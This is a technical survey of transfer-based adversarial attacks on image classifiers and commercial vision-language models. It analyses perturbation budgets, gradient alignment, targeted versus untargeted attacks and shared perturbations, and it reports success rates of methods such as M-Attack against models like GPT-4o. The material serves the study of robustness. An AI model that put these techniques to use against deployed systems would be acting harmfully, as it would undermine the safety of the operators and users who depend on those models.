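Transfer success can fall steeply as the budget shrinks, even for untargeted attacks on classifiers, which should tolerate a smaller budget because any wrong label counts as success. In Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiment, cutting the distortion by 40%, from 0.1 to 0.06, removed most of the perturbation's effect on a second network, even though the networks were small and the images simple.

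Benchmarks on photographs tend to fix ε at 16 and vary the victim model and the attack. Wang and colleagues computed untargeted perturbations on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tested them on other models. Convolutional networks scan the picture with small filters, while vision transformers cut it into patches and relate the patches to one another. The table shows four of their attacks on two convolutional networks, two transformers and one defended network.

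| Attack, computed on ResNet-50 at ε = 16 | VGG-16 (convolutional) | Inception-v3 (convolutional) | Swin (transformer) | ViT (transformer) | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 54.6% | 32.8% | 19.4% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| Iterated FGSM | 36.5% | 17.7% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 28.1% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| GRA, a stronger gradient-based attack | 84.6% | 81.9% | 70.9% | 46.3% | 49.7% |

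At the largest budget in common use, the momentum attack causes errors on 58% of images when the victim is VGG-16 and on 15% when it is ViT. GRA reaches 46% against ViT. Both attacks would presumably succeed less often against ViT at smaller budgets. On ResNet-50, whose weights the attacker used to compute the perturbations, the three iterative attacks succeed at least 97% of the time.

The defended network shows how training data can affect the results and how the scoring can mislead. It was adversarially trained, meaning that its training set included perturbed images. It mislabels about 40% of images under each of the three weaker attacks, whether the attack takes one step or ten, with or without momentum. Because the error rate hardly varies with the attack, the errors probably have another cause. Adversarial training often makes a network less accurate on ordinary photographs, and Wang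 and colleagues calculate the success rate by dividing the errors by all attacked images. Most of that 40% may therefore be images that the network would have mislabelled without an attack.

### A flat curve in medical imaging

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, report a result that appears to contradict the results above. They attacked classifiers on four medical image datasets (skin lesions, tissue slides, retinal images and chest X-rays), using seven untargeted attacks at five budgets from ε = 2 to ε = 32. Over the whole range, black-box success stayed between 75.5 and 79.0% when the victim was a convolutional network, and between 91.4 and 92.8% when it was a transformer. Because success barely changed over a sixteenfold increase in budget, the paper concludes that it is largely independent of perturbation size.

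The way the study counts success makes it doubtful that imperceptible transfer attacks already work very well in medicine. It reports the share of images that the victim model labels wrongly after the attack, but not the share it labelled wrongly before. This would matter little if the models were accurate, but they were probably very inaccurate, because Curl and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs and used them without further training on the medical images. A network that has never learned to tell one skin lesion from another can do little better than guess. Guessing evenly among the labels would be wrong 80% of the time on the retinal images (five classes), 86% on the skin lesions (seven) and 89% on the tissue slides (nine). These rates are about as high as the study's success rates.

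The perturbations do not seem to be causing these errors, because success rates depend little on the attack or the surrogate. Averaged over all models and collections, six of the seven attacks have black-box success rates between 80.5 and 81.4%. These six include FGSM, its iterated version and the momentum attack, which differ by up to 20 points against Inception-v3 in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Inception-v3 errs on 81.2 to 82.4% of images whichever convolutional network supplied the perturbation, and ResNet-50 on 72.0 to 73.5%. If the perturbations were causing the errors, a better attack or a more similar surrogate should cause more of them. The rates instead vary with the victim, as one would expect if each network had its own error rate on these images.

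The seventh attack, an ensemble, reaches 92.3%. According to the paper, it combines gradients from all the surrogates in the same architectural family, and the study draws its victims from those families. The attacker therefore seems to have used the victim's own gradients, which would make this a white-box result. The 92.3% is also nearly identical to the ensemble's white-box score of 93.4%.

The victims were also unusually similar to the surrogates. All seven networks started from ImageNet weights, and Curl and colleagues tested transfer only between convolutional networks or between transformers. Even if the models had been accurate and the count sound, this setting would favour transfer and be very different from attacking a commercial model whose architecture and training data are unknown.

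Some of the perturbations may have transferred at ε = 2. With access to the victim's weights, the attacks raised the error rate to at least 93% at every budget, so tiny changes can affect these networks. Testing whether they also transfer would require training the models on the medical images first, then counting only the images that the victim labelled correctly before the attack.

Strong attacks transfer on medical images when the budget is large. Zhao and colleagues ran targeted attacks against GPT-4o on chest X-rays at ε = 16. M-Attack succeeded on 92% of the X-rays and M-Attack-V2 on 97%, about as often as on ordinary photographs, while AnyAttack succeeded on only 5%. The choice of attack made a very large difference here, unlike in Curl and colleagues' results. Zhao and colleagues did not test smaller budgets on these images.

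## Why do differences between models matter more at small budgets?

Attacks fool Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 almost equally often at ε = 16, but at ε = 4 they succeed nearly three times as often on Grok 4.7. A short gradient calculation shows why a smaller budget can reveal such a difference. It approximates the loss as linear near the original image, which is more accurate for small changes than for large ones.

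### The first-order calculation

Let g_v and g_s be the gradients of the victim's and surrogate's losses at the original image. Suppose the victim makes an error once its loss has risen by m. A small perturbation δ raises the victim's loss by approximately ⟨g_v, δ⟩, which is the sum of each pixel value's change multiplied by the matching entry of g_v.

With white-box access, the attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the direction given by the sign of g_v. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the loss rises by ε·‖g_v‖₁, where ‖g_v‖₁ is the sum of the entries' absolute values. The budget needed for an error is

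$$\varepsilon_{\text{white}} = \frac{m}{\|g_v\|_1}$$

In a transfer attack, the attacker has only the signs of g_s. The step raises the victim's loss wherever the two gradients have the same sign and lowers it wherever they differ, so the attacker needs

$$\varepsilon_{\text{transfer}} = \frac{m}{\langle g_v,\operatorname{sign}(g_s)\rangle}$$

Dividing the second budget by the first removes m:

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{transfer}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{white}}} = \frac{1}{a},\qquad a = \frac{\langle g_v,\operatorname{sign}(g_s)\rangle}{\|g_v\|_1}$$

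The number a is the gradient alignment. It is 1 if all the signs agree and around 0 if they agree only by chance. If a is zero or negative, no budget is large enough in this approximation.

Suppose the white-box attack needs ε = 0.5 and the alignment is 0.05. The transfer attack then needs ε = 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. To succeed at ε = 4, it would need an alignment of at least 0.5 / 4 = 0.125.

If each pixel value is weighted by the size of its entry in g_v, an alignment of 0.05 means that the signs agree on 52.5% of the total weight, and 0.125 means that they agree on 56.25%. In this example, increasing the agreement by less than four percentage points would reduce the required budget from 10 to 4.

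*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives the same derivation in detail for the L2 norm. Under that norm, the ratio of the two rises in loss is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is the figure most studies report. The cosine equals *a* if the entries of the two gradients follow a joint normal distribution. Real gradients only roughly do, so a published cosine is a rough guide to *a*.

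At budget ε, the white-box attack succeeds on a share W(ε) of images. If a is the same for every image, the transfer attack succeeds on a share W(aε), so its curve is the white-box curve stretched horizontally by a factor of 1/a. The table uses a made-up victim model on which white-box attacks succeed 13% of the time at ε = 0.2, 39% at 0.4, 72% at 0.8, 93% at 1.6 and 99% at 3.2.

| Alignment a | Transfer success, ε = 4 | Transfer success, ε = 8 | Transfer success, ε = 16 |
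|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13% | 39% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 72% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 93% | 99% |

Raising the alignment from 0.05 to 0.2 increases the attack success rate by 27 percentage points at ε = 16 and by 59 points at ε = 4. At the larger budget, even a poorly aligned surrogate gets most images past the victim's threshold, so there is less room for better alignment to raise the success rate. At much smaller budgets, nearly every attack would fail, so the gap in percentage points would shrink again, but the ratio between the success rates would keep growing.

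A victim with smaller gradients produces the same pattern. The transfer budget is m / (a·‖g_v‖₁), so dividing ‖g_v‖₁ by four has the same effect as dividing a by four. Grok 4.7 could therefore be easier to fool than Gemini 3.8 Flash because its gradients are closer to the surrogates', because it reacts more strongly to small changes in general, or for both reasons, and success rates alone don't show which.

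### Where the straight line fails

In the three-pixel example from the start of this report, curvature makes the formula's prediction badly wrong at the larger step size. At the original image, the victim's gradient is (−0.2, −0.1, 0.6) and the signs of the surrogate's gradient are plus, minus, plus. The alignment is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, which is very high. For a step of one level, the formula predicts that the victim's loss will rise by 0.5, and it rises by 0.4. For a step of eight levels, the formula predicts a rise of 4.0, but FGSM lowers the victim's loss by 2.4 because it overshoots on the third pixel.

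Real networks can behave just as erratically. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) moved a photograph along the gradient direction of one network, VGG-16, and checked how another, ResNet-152, labeled it. As the distance grew, the label alternated between correct and wrong, with four separate ranges where it was wrong, so no single budget separates failed attacks from successful ones for a photograph like this.

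Iterated attacks depart from the formula in another way. PGD recomputes the surrogate's gradient after each step, so the final perturbation doesn't follow the signs of the gradient at the original image. If the steps are small and none of them gets projected back, the victim's loss rises by about

$$\sum_t \alpha\,\langle g_v(x^t),\operatorname{sign}(g_s(x^t))\rangle$$

The alignment along the whole path then matters, and it can drift from its starting value. The likely result, described in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, is that iterated FGSM beats the one-step version on the surrogate but transfers less well, which suggests that it overfits the surrogate. Wang and colleagues' benchmark shows the same reversal when the victim is VGG-16. The reversal isn't inevitable, though, as Zhang and colleagues cite an argument that iterated attacks can transfer well if their gradients are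 steered properly.

Pixel limits matter less. They cut off part of a large perturbation in very dark and very bright areas. A value of 250, for example, can rise by only 5 levels before it reaches 255. Rounding affects small perturbations. An 8-bit image can't store a change of half a level to every value, so the white-box attack in the worked example would have to change about half the values by one level and leave the rest alone.

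### How closely real gradients align

Liu and colleagues compared the gradients of five ImageNet classifiers, three versions of ResNet plus VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Averaged over 100 photographs, the cosine between the gradients of two different models was never above 0.04, so the gradients were nearly at right angles. Goodfellow and colleagues had explained transfer by perturbations that line up with weights shared across models, but they had tested this only on small images. Liu and colleagues conclude that this explanation doesn't hold for ImageNet models.

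"Almost orthogonal" directions can still be weakly related. If pixels were independent, two random directions in a 224 by 224 colour image would typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero. Neighbouring pixels aren't independent, so the true chance level is probably higher, but cosines of 0.02 to 0.04 suggest a weak shared component. Under the formula, cosines of that size would require a transfer budget 25 to 50 times the white-box budget.

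The same paper tested untargeted perturbations of two sizes on these models. The small ones averaged 1.2 to 1.6 levels out of 255 and the large ones about 23, measured as the root-mean-square change to the pixel values. The success rates below are averages calculated from the paper's results for both directions of transfer, so "two ResNets" covers all six combinations of ResNet surrogate and ResNet victim.

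| Surrogate and victim | Gradient cosine | Success, small perturbations | Success, large perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNets | 0.03–0.04 | 11.5% | 81% |
| A ResNet and VGG-16 | 0.02 | 8% | 80% |
| A ResNet and GoogLeNet | 0.01 | 3% | 75% |
| VGG-16 and GoogLeNet | 0.02 | 12.5% | 88% |

The small perturbations always fooled the surrogate, but how often they also fooled the victim depended strongly on the pair of models. They transferred nearly four times as often between two ResNets as between a ResNet and GoogLeNet, where the 3% success rate is hardly more than random noise would cause. With large perturbations, the difference nearly vanished. The stretched curve predicts this pattern, although perturbations transfer better between VGG-16 and GoogLeNet than the pair's cosine would suggest.

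The comparison has some weaknesses. Each rate for a single surrogate and victim is based on 100 photographs, and the last row uses only two such rates. The large perturbations also exceed a budget of ε = 16. At that size, Gaussian noise alone caused errors on 14 to 33% of images, so some of the apparent transfer would have happened without any alignment.

Liu and colleagues also took a flat slice through the space of images around one photograph and mapped where each model gave the correct label. The edges of these regions lined up well across all five models, although the gradients at the centre barely did. Only VGG-16 had a pocket of wrong answers inside its region, close to the original photograph. A small perturbation that lands in that pocket fools only VGG-16, while a larger one can reach the outer edge, where the models agree. If this pattern is common, alignment between models improves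 with distance from the original image, and a small budget confines the attacker to the area where the models differ most. The map illustrates this explanation but is weak evidence for it, because it covers only one photograph.

### Transformers and vision encoders

*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared 69 more recent ImageNet classifiers using PGD attacks at ε = 8. To keep the comparison fair, it used models with similar accuracy (79 to 83%) and counted only images that both models in a pair labelled correctly before the attack. The broad type of architecture (convolutional, transformer or MLP-Mixer) explained more of the variation in transfer than any other design feature. The design of the input layer also had a sizeable effect, about as large as that of the choice of normalisation or activation function.

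A model's input layer can affect transfer more than whether the model is a transformer or a convolutional network. Hwang and colleagues grouped models by how well attacks transferred between them, and the transformer Swin-T fell into the same group as the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T. Both begin by cutting the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. Two versions of ViT, one with patches of 16 by 16 pixels and the other 32 by 32, ended up in different groups. A plausible reason is that the patch grid shapes the fine pattern of the gradient, so the gradients of two models with the same grid are more likely to have matching signs.

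Hwang and colleagues measured the similarity between models by how well attacks transfer between them, partly because raw gradients are noisy. Their results show which models behave alike under attack but can't independently confirm that gradient alignment is the reason.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared gradients in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, using a transformer version of CLIP as the surrogate. They computed untargeted perturbations on a photograph, on random noise, and on the average of all images in the dataset, then added each perturbation to the photograph. All three kinds worked on the surrogate. On ALBEF and TCL, two vision-language models with a different design, the perturbations computed on noise or the average image lost much more of their effect than those computed on the photograph.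 The noise and average-image perturbations kept more of their effect on a convolutional version of CLIP.

The gradient cosines followed the same order. Perturbations computed on the photograph were better aligned with ALBEF and TCL, and those computed without a clear picture were better aligned with the other CLIP model than with ALBEF and TCL. Yu and colleagues infer that part of every perturbation is specific to the surrogate's family and has little to do with what the picture shows. That part would use up budget without affecting a victim from another family. Alignment can also vary within a single model, since its gradient changes when the attacker crops the picture differently.

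Nobody outside the company that owns a commercial model can measure alignment with it, because computing g_v requires the model's weights. Researchers who attack these models therefore have to assume something about the alignment. For example, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) proves that its way of matching image features beats a simpler one on the victim after one gradient step. The proof assumes that the matches chosen using the surrogate also have gradients that are better aligned with the victim's. That may be true, but it is close to assuming that the perturbation will transfer.

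### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues proposed three quantities to predict transfer. Two, the size of the victim's gradients (S) and the gradient alignment (R), come from the first-order formula. The third is the variability of the surrogate's loss (V), which is how much the loss at a given point changes if the attacker retrains the surrogate on a different sample of the same kind of data. If V is high, the perturbation may depend on features specific to one training run.

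To test all three, they trained several kinds of classifier, including linear models and small neural networks, to tell handwritten eights from nines. They trained the victim and the surrogate on separate sets of 5,900 digits. For each kind of classifier, they trained a complex version and a simpler one with stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's response smooth. They repeated everything ten times with new data. In a second set of experiments, they used software features from Android apps to test whether malware could pass as harmless.

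| Quantity | How the study tested it | Result on the digits |
|---|---|---|
| S, size of the victim's gradients | Compared white-box errors on the complex and simple versions | The simple version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors, for every kind of classifier tested |
| R, gradient alignment | Compared the cosine with the similarity of black-box and white-box perturbations, and with the ratio of errors they caused | Both correlations were statistically significant |
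| V, variability of the surrogate's loss | Compared it with the average transfer rate from each surrogate | Surrogates with more variable losses transferred less well |

The differences between complex and simple versions were very consistent. For the digits, every p-value was below 0.01, which is possible in a two-sided binomial test with ten repetitions only if all ten differ in the same direction. The results for Android malware were broadly similar.

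None of the three quantities is enough by itself. Demontis and colleagues warn that S and V are comparable only between models of the same kind. For example, the complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients in their study but wasn't the most vulnerable. R can be compared across surrogates, but it predicts only how close a transfer attack comes to a white-box attack on the same victim. If small changes hardly affect the victim, even a well-aligned surrogate won't help much.

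This also explains why transfer between two models in Liu and colleagues' results often depends on the direction, even though the cosine between them is the same both ways. Large perturbations computed on ResNet-152 left GoogLeNet correct on only 11% of images, while those computed on GoogLeNet left ResNet-152 correct on 39%. Random noise also disturbed GoogLeNet the most. GoogLeNet seems to be a sensitive victim model, and the cosine doesn't measure sensitivity.

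Demontis and colleagues recommend simple surrogates because these have more stable losses and gradients that tend to align better with the victim's. But simple surrogates make it harder to keep the perturbation unnoticed. Evading a simple model took larger changes than evading a complex one, and some of the altered digits looked different. Complex surrogates produced the smallest perturbations, but their losses have many nearby peaks that other models may not share.

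These experiments used two classes, small inputs and models that are tiny by current standards, and the digit tests also used the L2 norm. The results support the first-order account where it is most likely to hold, but provide little evidence about how much of the variation it would explain for a large vision encoder.

### Changing the alignment on purpose

A correlation between gradient alignment and transfer doesn't show that alignment causes transfer. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested this by training pairs of small digit classifiers to have either parallel or orthogonal gradients, with eight pairs of each. The median transfer success rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the orthogonal ones. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) applied the same idea to models trained on CIFAR-10,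 a collection of small photographs, and on ImageNet, and transfer again fell as alignment fell.

This is the best evidence that gradient alignment itself matters, but it isn't conclusive, since training for orthogonal gradients may also change the gradients' size or the shape of the loss. And 17% is well above zero, so even models trained this way share some weaknesses.

A recent result fits the theory less well. *FlyHack* (2026) computed perturbations on six small convolutional networks and 50 models of a fly's visual system, then tested every perturbation on every model. Some perturbations were just large enough to fool the surrogate, while others had a fixed size, which was generally more effective.

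| Surrogate and victim | Mean gradient cosine | Transfer, smallest size that fools the surrogate | Transfer, fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fly models | 0.14 | 15% | 61% |
| Two convolutional networks of the same size | −0.08 | 29% | 50% |

For both kinds of model, perturbations transferred much less often when they were only just large enough to fool the surrogate. At that size, they transferred half as often between fly models as between convolutional networks, even though the fly models' gradients were better aligned. Perturbations transferred between the convolutional networks 29% of the time, although the cosine between the networks' gradients was slightly below zero, where the formula predicts no transfer on average.

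One possible reason is that the smallest effective perturbation differs between surrogates, so the two groups didn't have equal budgets. A mean cosine can also hide pairs or images with good alignment. The comparison included only two convolutional networks of each size, so a few unusual ones could have changed the average. Still, the result is a reason not to predict transfer from a mean cosine alone.

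### Why targeted attacks suffer more

An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier can use whichever of the 999 wrong labels is easiest to reach, while the label chosen for a targeted attack may start with a much lower score than the correct one.

Suppose the correct label leads its nearest rival by 2 points and the attacker's chosen label by 10. If the gradients have the same size and alignment for both labels, a targeted attack needs five times the budget of an untargeted one. In the earlier worked example, the white-box budget rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and the transfer budget from 10 to 50. If the alignment is also half as good for the chosen label, the transfer budget doubles to 100.

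In Liu and colleagues' experiments, untargeted perturbations computed on one model, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 levels, caused errors on 61 to 95% of images when applied to another. Targeted perturbations of the same size always produced the chosen label on the surrogate, but did so at most 4% of the time on other models. Raising the change to about 31 levels brought the highest rate to only 5%. This increase was modest, so the result doesn't rule out success with a much larger perturbation.

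The longer distance to the chosen label is probably only part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues also sent 100 targeted images, computed on VGG-16, to Clarifai's commercial image-labelling service. Judging by eye, they found that the service returned labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of the images, but labels close to the chosen one for only 2%. The perturbations often moved the service away from the correct answer but rarely towards the chosen one, as one would expect if the models' gradients align less well for a specific wrong answer than for leaving the correct one. This evidence is indirect, because Liu and colleagues did not measure the alignment of targeted gradients.

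Different models sometimes give the same wrong label. When an untargeted perturbation fooled two of the five classifiers, their wrong labels matched 13 to 40% of the time, even though with so many labels they would very rarely match by chance. This helps the attacker only if the shared label is the one they want.

The first-order approximation is also less useful for targeted attacks. A single step along the gradient produced the chosen label only about 1% of the time, even on the surrogate. To find out why, Liu and colleagues examined a plane containing VGG-16's gradient direction and found at most 21 of the 1,000 labels in it. To reach most labels, the attacker has to take many steps and follow the curvature of the surrogate's loss, which makes the perturbation more likely to become specific to that surrogate.

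Another problem, identified in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (2020), is that the surrogate's gradient shrinks over the iterations of a targeted attack. With the usual loss, this is because the surrogate becomes confident in the chosen label, so little loss remains. Some attacks use momentum, which adds each new gradient to a running total of earlier ones. In these attacks, the later gradients barely change the direction set by the early steps, whether or not that direction works against the victim model.

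M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 are also targeted attacks, so their success rates at ε = 4 are low partly because it is hard to make a victim model describe one particular picture.

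## Is there always a small perturbation that fools many models?

A transfer attack at ε = 4 may fail because no perturbation that small fools both the surrogate and the victim, or because one exists but the attacker can't find it without the victim's gradients. In the first case, the success rate at ε = 4 will level off at a low value, however good attacks become. In the second, better attacks will succeed on more and more images at the same ε, and an attacker with both models' gradients would succeed on nearly all of them.

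Poor search explains at least part of the gap. At ε = 4, M-Attack-V2 succeeds at least twice as often as M-Attack on each of the five newer commercial models. For the images on which only M-Attack-V2 succeeded, a small enough perturbation existed, but M-Attack didn't find it. A failed attack doesn't show that every other perturbation would have failed too.

### The budget for fooling several models at once

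The first-order calculation gives a rough idea of how much budget a shared perturbation needs. Take k models whose gradients at the original image are unrelated but similar in size, and suppose that a white-box attack on any one of them needs a budget of ε_white. An attacker who has all k gradients can add them up and step by the sign of the sum. If the entries follow independent normal distributions, this step raises each model's loss by 1/√k of what an attack on that model alone would achieve. The shared perturbation therefore needs

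$$\varepsilon_{\text{shared}} \approx \sqrt{k}\;\varepsilon_{\text{white}}$$

The table applies this to the white-box budgets from the earlier worked example, 0.5 for an untargeted attack and 2.5 for a targeted one.

| Models fooled at once | Untargeted budget | Targeted budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 64 | 4.0 | 20.0 |

In this approximation, a single untargeted perturbation at ε = 4 could fool dozens of models, but an attacker could not find it from one surrogate. A perturbation based on only one model's gradient would have about zero alignment with every other model's gradient, so no realistic budget would be enough to fool the other models. A shared targeted perturbation at ε = 4 could fool two unrelated models but not three.

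The white-box budgets are made up, and the gradients of real models are weakly related and change with distance. Still, the calculation suggests that the answer may differ between untargeted and targeted attacks.

### An existence proof and its assumptions

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proved that shared perturbations exist if images come from a smooth generator. The generator turns a list of d random numbers, drawn from a standard normal distribution, into an image. Smooth means that a small change to the numbers makes only a small change to the image. In the simplest case, moving the numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t, with both distances in the L2 norm.

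Now take two classifiers that disagree on a generated image with probability at most p. Neither may favour one label too heavily (the proof requires each label's share plus p to be at most one half). Theorem 3 then gives a lower bound on the probability that a single perturbation of L2 norm r or less changes both classifiers' labels for a random image:

$$P \;\ge\; 1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-r^2/(2L^2)}-2p$$

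Without the last term, this is the paper's bound for one classifier, so requiring the same perturbation to fool both classifiers lowers the bound by 2p. If each classifier mislabels 5% of images, the two disagree on at most 10%, and the reduction is at most 20 percentage points. At r = 2L, the guaranteed share of images falls from 83% for one classifier to 63% for two.

The proof uses a property of normal distributions. If a set of points holds at least half of the probability, nearly every other point lies within a few units of it, however many dimensions there are. The points whose images neither classifier labels "cat" form such a set. Most points that produce a cat image therefore have a close neighbour whose image both classifiers label as something else. Because the generator is smooth, the two images are also close, and the difference between them is the shared perturbation.

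The altered picture is then also an image that the generator could have produced, and it may show something other than a cat. Fawzi and colleagues point out that their results cover any classifier, including human vision, so small changes would fool people too if the generator were very smooth and d were large. They argue that if people do resist small changes, such a generator can't describe natural images well.

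The bounds are also too loose to determine what happens at ε = 4. Fawzi and colleagues estimated the single-classifier bound using generators with d = 100. For a quarter of images, it guarantees that the classifier can be fooled by a perturbation of at most 10% of the image's norm on CIFAR-10, and at most 36% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. If an image's pixel values have a root mean square of 128 levels, 10% of its norm is a change of about 13 levels per value, more than three times what ε = 4 allows. Extending the bound to two classifiers weakens it further. An L2 limit also lets the attacker concentrate large changes on a few pixels, which an L∞ limit forbids.

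Real networks are far more fragile than the bound requires. On a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images, changes of about 0.02% of the norm fooled two ordinary networks, and 0.2% fooled an adversarially trained one. The theorem guarantees only perturbations hundreds of times larger than the ones attacks find on an ordinary network, so we can't use it to tell whether two networks share any of the tiny ones.

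### Predictive patterns that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause of sharing in the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it goes with the correct label on average, and robust if it still does after an attacker has applied the worst perturbation in the permitted set Δ:

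$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0\qquad\quad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A feature can be useful without being robust, meaning that it helps classify ordinary pictures but a small perturbation can reverse it. Classifiers learn such features because standard training rewards only accuracy.

To test whether these features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training picture a new label chosen at random, then perturbed the picture slightly until a standard network assigned it that label. To a person, the collection looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this collection alone, and it classified ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs with good accuracy. The perturbations must therefore have carried real information about what cats look like, in a form that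 people don't notice.

Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features should affect both. If so, small shared perturbations exist, and an attacker can find them using a surrogate trained on similar data. This should work less well when the target model was trained on different data or for a different task.

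It doesn't cover every perturbation either. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't use predictive features at all.

Researchers disagree about how meaningful non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which disputes the theory, describes robust features as rich in edges and colour combinations, and non-robust ones as noise that means nothing to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless on their own but are linked to patterns a person would recognise, while others respond to artefacts of the dataset. It reports that exploiting the link to recognisable patterns produces highly effective targeted transfer attacks.

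### How many directions two models share

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the overlap between models directly. They counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations fool the same network on the same image. To first order, if a full step along the gradient raises the loss n times as much as needed, about n² perpendicular directions each raise it just enough, so a fivefold overshoot gives about 25 directions.

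They tested this on MNIST digits with perturbations of L2 norm 5 or less, which is about 46 levels per pixel if spread evenly.

| Type of network | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the victim | Victim's errors on random mixtures of the directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 63% |

The often-quoted figure of 25 shared dimensions comes from simple, fully connected networks. Convolutional networks, which are closer to those used in practice, shared only about two.

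The number of directions also grows with the square of the perturbation budget, because the overshoot is proportional to the size of the perturbation. Halving the budget would reduce 44 directions to 11, and quartering it would leave two or three. The attacker would then have far fewer chances of picking a direction on the surrogate that also works on the victim.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far they had to move an image along the surrogate's adversarial direction before each network changed its label. The surrogate's label changed at an average distance of 1.64, and the two networks' boundaries lay 0.32 apart, so a perturbation about a fifth larger was enough, on average, to cross both. When the victim was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, still less than two fifths of the original distance. So for small digit networks, shared perturbations exist and an ordinary gradient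 attack finds them. ImageNet classifiers seem to be very different, since their gradients are nearly at right angles to each other.

### Two vulnerable models with no transfer

A shared perturbation can exist even when there is no sign of it in either model. Tramèr and colleagues constructed such a case by training a linear model and a quadratic model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The linear model weighs each pixel separately, while the quadratic model can also multiply pairs of pixels. At first, more than 60% of perturbations transferred between them.

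Tramèr and colleagues then allowed negative pixel values and added a mark to two pixels near the centre of every image. The two values had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The product of the two pixels identifies the digit perfectly, so the quadratic model used it. The linear model did not use the mark, because neither pixel alone gives any information about the digit.

After training on these images, both models were still vulnerable to small perturbations. Ordinary gradient perturbations fooled the linear model, and changing the signs in the mark fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation transferred to the other model, but combining them fooled both.

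In this example, the attacker's only problem is finding the right perturbation. An attacker who has only the linear model can't learn that the mark matters, however carefully they optimise. The example is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether real datasets behave like this. Something similar could happen if a commercial vision encoder relies on patterns that CLIP ignores.

*TRS* (2021), which proposes a way of training groups of models so that attacks transfer poorly between them, derives bounds on transfer from two properties. One is S, the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients over all images and labels. The other is smoothness, or how slowly a model's gradient changes as the image changes. For a targeted attack, the lower bound has the form

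$$P(\text{transfer}) \;\ge\; C-k\sqrt{1-S}$$

where C and k depend on how well the attack works on the surrogate, the models' error rates and their smoothness. More similar gradients raise the guaranteed minimum, and less smooth models lower it.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If the attack always works on the surrogate and the remaining constants are small, as *TRS* assumes, k is at least about 1.4 and C is at most 1. The bound then exceeds zero only if S is above 0.5, and the cosines between ImageNet classifiers are far below that.

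The paper also proves an upper bound on transfer, which must be low between smooth models with orthogonal gradients. Orthogonal gradients alone don't guarantee low transfer, because two models' boundaries can be very close together even when their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. This might help explain why perturbations in the *FlyHack* experiment transferred between convolutional networks whose gradients had a slightly negative cosine. It also suggests that a low cosine is a more reliable sign of low transfer at small perturbation budgets, where the gradient has less distance in which to change direction.

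### Do perturbations transfer because they show the target?

An attack might transfer best when it adds a faint picture of the target class that any good vision model would recognise. Tramèr and colleagues tested a very simple version on images of the digits 3 and 7. They shifted each image towards the other class along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, without using any model. At an L2 norm of 4, or about 36 levels per pixel, accuracy fell as follows.

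| Model | Ordinary digits | Perturbed digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The correct digit remained obvious to people, but some images showed a faint "ghost" of another digit. The perturbation worked on all four kinds of model because it contained part of what distinguishes a 3 from a 7.

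Attacks on vision-language models show signs of something similar. Li and colleagues found that the perturbations in failed attacks by older methods looked almost like uniform noise, and they credit M-Attack's success to recognisable details of the target image. They use the phrase "rough shapes" for two weaker attacks, SSA-CWA and AnyAttack, which they criticise for lacking fine detail, and they don't claim that M-Attack produces conspicuous shapes.

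*Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Yao, Zhu and Zhang, 2026) amplifies the perturbations from several attacks meant to make a model describe a picture of shoes as a giraffe. One of these attacks, PSI, is the paper's own. It has no ε limit on the finished image and instead uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to blend features of the target into the original picture. The success rates in the table are for the paper's whole test set.

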